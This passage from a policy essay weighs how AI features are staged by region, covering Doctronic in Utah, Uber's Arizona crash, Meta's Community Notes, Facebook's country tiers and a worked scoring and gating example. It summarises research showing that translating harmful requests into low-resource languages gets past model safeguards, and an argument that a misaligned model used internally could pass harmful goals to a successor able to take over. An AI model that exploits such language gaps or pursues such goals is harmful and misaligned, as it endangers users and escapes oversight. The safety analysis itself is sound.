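A release limited to one state is hard to contain, because people commute across state lines every day and a phone's network address often points to the wrong state. Doctronic avoids most of this problem because it may renew prescriptions only for Utah residents, and each renewal has to go through a pharmacist licensed in Utah. An online companion has no such checkpoint. A company that wants to test one on a few Americans would usually learn more from a random 1% of the country.

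States also differ in how well they can respond. Utah's office can end a pilot immediately, and New York is building expertise by giving its financial regulator power to make and enforce rules under the RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). But Utah has asked its medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals, and a small office that supervises dozens of companies may start to rely on what those companies tell it.

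One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company chose Utah partly because the state had the "most mature AI sandbox" and was friendly to technology. Doctronic talked to regulators in Arizona while its Utah pilot was still in the first stage. The Utah agreement does not require Arizona to wait for the results, or Doctronic to show them to anyone there.

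## When is geography the right way to stage, and which region should go first?

Doctronic had to begin in one state because only Utah had agreed to let its system renew prescriptions. Most companies can choose whether to limit a release to a random share of users, vetted users, a weaker version or one region. A region is the best choice mainly when a feature affects a whole community or depends on local institutions such as banks, courts and newspapers.

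### Four ways to limit a release

| Limit | What it reveals best | What harm it contains | Who has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random share of users | Effects on individuals, compared with a control group | The number of users harmed, in every country at once | People who lose the draw |
| Vetted users | How experts use the feature and break it | Deliberate misuse by strangers | People and countries with no vetted organisation |
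| Reduced capability | How the public uses a milder version | Harm from the missing function | People with a good reason to use that function |
| One region | Effects on communities and institutions | Harm tied to a place | Everyone elsewhere, however great their need |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an example of staging by reduced capability. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, separate AI systems check for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). When they detect one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic then relaxed the limits slightly so that Fable 5.1 would help people look for vulnerabilities in source code. This kind of staging treats users the same wherever they live. But a company can't learn how the public would use a function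 the public doesn't have, so it still needs vetted users or a small trial.

Releasing a feature to a random share of users usually gives better evidence than releasing it to one region, because every country then has its own control group. Random release fails when an effect appears only if many people in the same place have the feature. Suppose a company wants to know whether AI group chats change how pupils in a class of 30 treat each other. If it gives the feature to a random 1% of pupils, only about 4% of classes will have at least two pupils with it.

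The company could release the feature in randomly chosen schools or towns instead of a whole country, and compare hundreds that have it with hundreds that don't. A country is the right unit when the effect occurs through something national, such as the press, as when Facebook's Explore test cut the audience of Slovak and Serbian newspapers.

Some features need a large population of users to work. Community Notes, which Meta launched in the United States in 2025, lets users add explanations to other people's posts. A note appears only if enough contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful, and each note must link to a source (Meta, 2025). A random 1% of users would provide too few raters for most posts. Contributors also need independent newspapers and websites to cite, which some countries lack.

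The spending assistant is a harder case because its main harm falls on individuals, so a random share of subscribers worldwide would measure it well. But the company would need staff who could handle complaints in 40 countries and deal with the banks in each. Starting in one country lets it do this properly in one place, and giving the assistant to a random fifth of subscribers there still provides a control group. So the claim that staging by region suits only community effects and institutions holds up fairly well, if "institutions" includes the company's own support desk.

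### The cost of making people wait

Staging achieves little when a new model is barely more capable than one that everyone already has. Criminals could use the old model, and the first stage would reveal few new problems. If the company also tests for dangerous capabilities and monitors misuse well, staging may be unnecessary.

But a feature can greatly change what a model is allowed to do even when the model itself has improved only slightly. The spending assistant might run on a model people have used for a year, but its access to their bank cards would still be new. Companies' other safeguards also fail, as OpenAI's did when it released the sycophantic version of ChatGPT.

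Delaying even an ordinary feature deprives users of its benefits. If the spending assistant saves each subscriber $2 a month, a three-month wait costs almost 10 million people about $60 million in total. If a hidden flaw would hit one user in 1,000, the wait is worthwhile only if victims would lose more than $6,000 each on average. If there is only an even chance that such a flaw exists, the threshold rises to $12,000. Even these figures assume that the small release would reveal the flaw and that a worldwide launch would harm every potential victim before anyone noticed. A three-month wait is therefore hard to justify if the risk is wrongly booked flights, much easier if it is emptied savings accounts, and easier still if it is deaths.

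*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, raises a different objection, that while the public waits for a powerful model, its developer can use it internally to build the next one. The essay argues that this internal use is the greatest danger, because a model with harmful goals could pass them on to a successor capable of taking over. Intervening when the company wants to release that successor would probably be too late. Delaying public release also widens the gap between what insiders have and what everyone else can see, which concentrates power and leaves society less prepared. For example, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos since 24 February 2026, and the public still didn't have it four months later.

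The essay tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. It concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that early release has a serious drawback because rival developers can use the model to speed up their own research.

This argument applies much more to new models than to new features. Portuguese users who wait three months for the card-paying function can still use the underlying model. A regional release also makes the feature publicly available somewhere, so journalists and independent researchers can try it without the company's permission. But the essay's objection would apply to a long rollout. With eight waves of countries two months apart, as in the earlier stepped-wedge example, the last wave would wait 14 months, which is far too long for a frontier model.

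Delaying release in some regions can be dangerous when a tool helps people attack computers, because those regions could face new attacks without the tool to defend themselves. For example, if only one country has access to an agent that finds software flaws, criminals there could use it against a hospital abroad whose staff can't yet use it to find and fix the same flaws.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends staged release because it gives society time to adapt. It suggests that in cybersecurity, defenders could use the most advanced systems to repair flaws before weaker, widely available systems can exploit them. That head start protects only the places where defenders have access, so a company should give vetted defenders in every region access before it opens such a tool to the public in any of them. This would avoid the uneven access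 that countries had to Mythos. Biology may call for reduced capability instead. According to the AI Futures Notes essay, defence is probably harder in biology than in cybersecurity, but a model can refuse dangerous requests without hindering defenders as much.

### Minimum conditions and preferences

A company that stages a release by region has to choose where to start. Meta faced a version of this problem when it planned to expand Community Notes abroad, and it asked the Oversight Board, a body it had created to review its content decisions, which countries to leave out. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, sets out seven factors, including repression and language.

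The Board gave the most weight to cases where the feature could itself cause harm, and less to cases where the notes would merely fail to correct a falsehood. A repressive government might identify and punish contributors, so the Board said Meta should stay out of such countries until it has tested its privacy protections against simulated attacks. It also said Meta should not launch in a country in crisis or prolonged conflict, and should wait until after a major election if the notes could mislead voters and its safeguards are too weak. The Board added that several moderate problems together could justify leaving a country out.

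Meta promised only part of this. Its June 2026 reply, *Community Notes PAO*, says that Meta's criteria "may include a risk matrix" and that the company will consider delaying launches around elections.

The division between minimum conditions and preferences suits risky AI features too. At a minimum, someone outside the company must be able to stop the feature, and people must have a working way to report harm. Fluent speakers must have tested the safeguards in the local languages, and the company must have set aside money for compensation. An imminent election should rule a country out if the feature could mislead voters. The company can then consider the number of users and the benefit to residents when choosing between the remaining countries.

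### Uber moves to Arizona

In December 2016 California told Uber to get a permit before testing self-driving cars on its roads. Lincoln Daily News' *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* reports that Uber refused to apply, arguing that the rules did not cover cars constantly monitored by a person. Uber had registered 16 such cars in California, according to KPBS (2016), a San Diego broadcaster. Uber shipped its cars to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, had promised them "open arms and wide open roads". Arizona's transport department (ADOT) advertised on its *Self-Driving Vehicles* page that the state required no special permits.

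On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it identified an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent sudden stops after false alarms, and relied on the employee behind the wheel to take over, but she had been looking at her phone.

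Arizona's rules required only that someone, in the car or elsewhere, be able to direct its movement if necessary. Uber had no safety plan and no safety department, and nobody in the state government had asked to see either. Ducey suspended the tests eight days after the crash, so the state could stop Uber but had no routine way of learning that it should. The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause and listed the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* calls on states to make developers apply before testing and explain their plans.

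It is unclear whether California's permit process would have caught the fault, since Uber was also testing in San Francisco by 2018. But the permit requirement evidently didn't drive the industry away, because 62 developers had permits by the time the NTSB issued its report.

Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and that did not reveal the fault either. By the rule of three, even 50,000 runs without a fatal crash are consistent with a rate as high as one every 17,000 runs. A test with someone crossing outside a crosswalk would have been far more informative, and Uber could have run it on a private track.

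### Safeguards outside English

A feature can pass every safety test in English and still be unsafe in the first region's language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts the best-known demonstration. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach took harmful requests that a leading model almost always refused in English and translated them into languages with little training data. The share that got past the model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%.

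The best models have since improved a great deal. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on safe and harmful requests in ten African languages and in English translation. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the safety of their responses from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 97 in the African languages and 99 in English. Sol belongs to the same model family as Luna, so it may have been lenient, but a two-point gap is still small. Models that companies can download and run themselves did much worse. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 69 in the African languages and 88 in English, and Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B scored 32 and 76.

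Two other tests also found that safety was weaker outside English. The benchmark *LSR* (2026) reports that refusals of harmful requests fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama 3.1 8B with 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 across the other five languages, or about 9%. Gaikwad used machine translation and an automatic judge, so the exact rate is uncertain. A company that builds its feature on a cheap open model should expect a larger gap than one that uses the best model available.

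Refusal rates can also make a model look safer than it is. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers were garbled or incomplete. An automatic test may count such an answer as a refusal. The same model would also fail someone asking for help in a crisis, which is itself a danger for a voice companion. Fluent speakers therefore need to read the answers.

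They should also test with language as people really speak it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that developers of filtering tools now report covering as many as 119 languages, but rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. It also cites evidence that requests mixing two languages get unsafe answers more often than English ones. The way the mother in Kibera switched between Swahili and Sheng would have been a good test case.

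Weak reporting can hide these failures. Gaikwad points out that databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so they miss harm elsewhere. A country may have no recorded incidents because nobody is recording them.

### Facebook's country tiers

Facebook's record shows how unevenly a company can protect countries where its product is already open. Platformer's *The tier list* draws on documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. At the end of 2019 Facebook sorted countries by how much protection it would give their elections:

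- **Tier zero:** Brazil, India and the United States got "war rooms" that monitored the network continuously.
- **Tier one:** Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy got similar help, with less enforcement.
- **Tier two:** Another 22 countries went without war rooms.
- **Tier three:** In the rest of the world, Facebook reviewed election posts only if its moderators passed them on.

Facebook put Ethiopia, Myanmar and Pakistan in its highest risk category but had no software for detecting misinformation in any of them. It also had none for detecting hate speech in Ethiopia, which was then in a civil war. Facebook's own investigators found that even in India, it missed much inflammatory content because it lacked detection tools for Hindi and Bengali.

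Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that the company was following United Nations principles by putting the most severe risks first. Meta's *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (2021) adds that the company reviewed its ranking of countries every six months and had hired moderators in 12 new languages that year. Some ranking is reasonable, since no company can do everything at once. But Facebook was ranking countries that already had its product. A company planning a regional rollout can build each region's protections first and withhold the feature there until they work.

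According to the documents, Facebook typically needed a year to build hate speech detection for a priority country. The spending assistant's observation period is three months, so a company that releases a feature in a language without such protection can't expect to add it before the gate.

### Should a company start at home?

Launching first in the company's home region has several advantages. The engineers speak the language, the company's lawyers know the courts, and local reporters are watching. The executives who approve the launch also share some of the risk with their neighbours. A home-first rule would have kept Uber, based in San Francisco, under California's supervision. It would also have kept Microsoft from testing its Sydney chatbot in India, where the company overlooked a public complaint.

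A feature's good record at home may not hold in other countries. Meta planned to refine Community Notes in the United States before expanding. In its request to the Oversight Board, Meta acknowledged that disagreement in some countries follows ethnic divisions more than political ones, which could change how the system works. The Board described a worse possibility: two large groups that disagree about politics might share a prejudice against a minority, and the system could treat their agreement as a sign of quality and publish a hateful note. Meta can't learn from American results how often this would happen in India, where religion, language and caste overlap.

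Outsiders also learned little from Meta's American launch. More than a year after announcing the programme, the company gave the Board only broad figures, in confidence, and the Board could not assess how well the notes worked.

For the next step, the Board recommended starting in places similar to those where Meta already had data. This limits surprises but delays learning about the places where they are most likely. A better plan would be for a company to start in its home region, then open the feature to only a small share of users in a second region with a different language and institutions.

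A company should therefore release first in its home market by default, and should have to explain publicly why it wants to start elsewhere. Good reasons include a weak regulator at home, or a feature meant for a problem that hardly exists there, such as malaria. If the home market is as large as the United States, the company should also start with a fraction of it. Google did not do this when it launched AI Overviews by default in the United States.

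### Scoring three countries

Suppose a company is deciding which of three invented countries should get its voice companion first. Aldria is the company's home market, with 9 million users. Benora has only 1.5 million users but a strong regulator and a generous compensation scheme. Cassia has 5 million users and very few psychiatrists, so the companion could help more people there. All three meet the minimum conditions, and none has an election within six months.

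The company scores each country from 1 to 5. It then tries three sets of weights, one each to prioritize limiting harm, learning about small effects and helping people in need.

| Criterion | Aldria | Benora | Cassia | Weight: limit harm | Weight: learn | Weight: help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop the feature | 3 | 5 | 3 | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Incident reporting | 4 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
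| Language testing | 5 | 4 | 3 | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Number of users | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5% | 45% | 10% |
| Benefit to residents | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Compensation | 3 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 5% | 10% |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results gives a different winner each time:

| Main aim | Aldria | Benora | Cassia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit harm | 3.65 | **4.55** | 3.15 |
| Learn | **4.35** | 3.40 | 3.55 |
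| Help | 3.00 | 3.60 | **4.10** |

Moderate changes in the weights can change the result. With equal weights, Benora wins. If the other five criteria share the remaining weight equally, Aldria overtakes Benora once the number of users counts for more than a quarter of the total, and Cassia overtakes Benora once the benefit to residents counts for more than a third. A company that chose its weights after seeing the scores could justify almost any country, so it should publish the weights before scoring the countries.

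The example also shows why minimum conditions matter. If Cassia's regulator had no power to stop the companion, Cassia would score zero on that criterion but still beat Benora by 3.8 to 3.6 under the weights that favour help, because a large benefit can make up for a missing safeguard in a weighted average. A minimum condition would exclude Cassia until someone there could switch the companion off.

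Benora is probably the best place to start, because the company knows least about the risks at the beginning. Its 1.5 million users are enough to detect a 20% rise in signs of psychosis or mania, but not a 10% rise. Aldria and Cassia could follow together, each with a random control group. With more users, the company could look for smaller effects, and Cassia would not have to wait for a third round.

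### A sample gate

Before launching in Benora, the company could publish the following conditions for moving on to Aldria and Cassia. It would give the companion to a random half of Benora's users for 12 weeks, and an independent board would judge the results. The numbers are illustrative, and the company should set the real ones with clinicians and the regulator.

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
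| Signs of psychosis or mania | The 95% uncertainty range for any rise, compared with the control group, ends below 20% |
| Serious incidents | Outside clinicians have reviewed every report and traced no deaths and at most two hospital admissions to the companion |
| Language safety | Fluent speakers find at most 3 unsafe answers in 1,000 difficult test conversations in each main language, counting garbled answers as unsafe |
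| Reporting | At least 95 of 100 planted complaints reach the safety team within 24 hours |
| Rollback | In a surprise drill, the company switches the companion off for a test group within 30 minutes |
| Compensation | The company has paid at least 90% of valid claims within 30 days |
| Next regions | The companion has passed the same language tests there, and no major election is due within six months |

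With 750,000 people in each half, the company should expect about 525 people in the control group to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. To meet the first condition, the measured rise in the final week would have to be below about 6%. A harmless companion would pass about 84% of the time, one that raised the rate by 10% would pass about 30% of the time, and one that raised it by 20% would pass 2.5% of the time. Holding back about one harmless companion in six seems acceptable for a product that could make people seriously ill. These odds depend on clinicians being able to tell real cases from false alarms.

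The language test needs 1,000 conversations because a much smaller sample leaves too much uncertainty. Gaikwad's English result was perfect, but it came from only 75 requests, so the true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 4%. Three unsafe answers in 1,000 conversations would support a true rate below about 0.8%.

An employee or a volunteer would test whether the reporting system works at all by sending the planted complaints through the app, the support forum and the regulator, in every main language. If Microsoft had done this in India, it would probably have discovered that its support staff didn't know what Sydney was.

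If clinicians trace a death to the companion before the 12 weeks end, the company should switch it off at once. The gate also needs deadlines for expansion. The board could have two weeks to decide whether the companion passes and, if it does, the company could have another 30 days to open the next regions. Otherwise, people in Cassia could wait a long time for a companion that had already passed, as families in parts of Ghana did for the malaria vaccine.
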